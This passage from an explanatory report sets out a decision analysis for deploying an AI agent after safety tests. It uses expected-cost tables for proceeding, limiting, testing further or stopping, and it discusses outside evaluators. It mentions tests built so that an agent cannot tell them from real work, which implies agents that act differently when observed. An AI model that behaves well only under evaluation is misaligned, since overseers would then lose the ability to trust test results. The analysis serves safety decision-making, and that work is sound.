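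Despite these limits, a serious fault that Apollo or METR finds and publishes will be good evidence, because OpenAI's control over access makes such findings harder to obtain. A favourable report will be weaker evidence, since a narrow search could have missed a fault. Kaur argues that outside evaluators are most useful when they judge whether a set of tests is good enough to support the claim based on it. Transluce's assignment comes closest to this.

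### Proceed, limit, test further or stop

After a pass, the invented company can use the agent freely, use it with limits and observation, run another test first, or give it up. The choice depends on the probability of the hazard, now 8.6%, and on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. As in the rule for choosing an evidence threshold, L is how many times worse it would be to release a hazardous agent than to give up a safe one.

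Suppose the limits sacrifice 20% of a safe agent's value but prevent 95% of the damage from a hazardous one. Suppose also that another test costs 0.05 in delay. This is the test that no agent can distinguish from real work, which has a 4.2% chance of exposing the hazard. If the agent fails, the company gives it up, and if it passes, the company takes whichever option is then cheapest. These are the expected costs:

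| Value of L | Proceed | Proceed with limits | Test further | Stop | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.91 | Proceed, by a small margin |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.91 | Proceed with limits |
| 100 | 8.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.91 | Test further, then use limits |
| 1,000 | 86 | 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | Stop |

With L at 10, for example, the expected loss from proceeding is 8.6% × 10, or 0.86. With limits, a hazardous agent does only a twentieth of the damage, which contributes 0.04 to the expected loss, and the value lost if the agent is safe contributes another 0.18. The expected loss from stopping is 0.91 in every row because there is a 91% chance that the company would be giving up a safe agent.

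The same clean record therefore justifies a different decision in each row. Further testing is worthwhile when it could change a costly decision. When L is 10, it costs too much because the limits already prevent most of the damage. When L is 1,000, passing this one test would not show that the agent is safe enough to use, so the company would be paying for a result that could not change its decision.

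If a longer delay raised the cost of the extra test from 0.05 to 0.25, testing further would cost 0.65 when L is 100, slightly more than using limits straight away. If the limits prevented only half the damage, they would cost 4.5 when L is 100, and stopping would be cheapest.

False reassurance can lead a company to the wrong decision here even if it estimates the losses correctly. With L at 100, a company that believed the 0.13% figure would expect to lose 0.13 by proceeding and 0.21 by adding limits, so it would not add them. At 8.6%, the expected loss from proceeding is actually 8.6.

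A company may also change its choice as it learns more, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model and then allowed limited use. OpenAI made its new safeguards deliberately conservative at first, then adjusted them to interrupt users less often. Limited use is often a sensible first step when a full release would be hard to reverse, because it produces evidence while containing any damage.

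The value of L depends on whose losses the company counts. The company bears most of the losses from delay, but if the agent works on customers' servers, the customers bear much of the loss from a wrong deletion. A company that counts only its own losses might set L at 10 and proceed with limits. If the customers' losses raise the true figure to 1,000, the company should have stopped.
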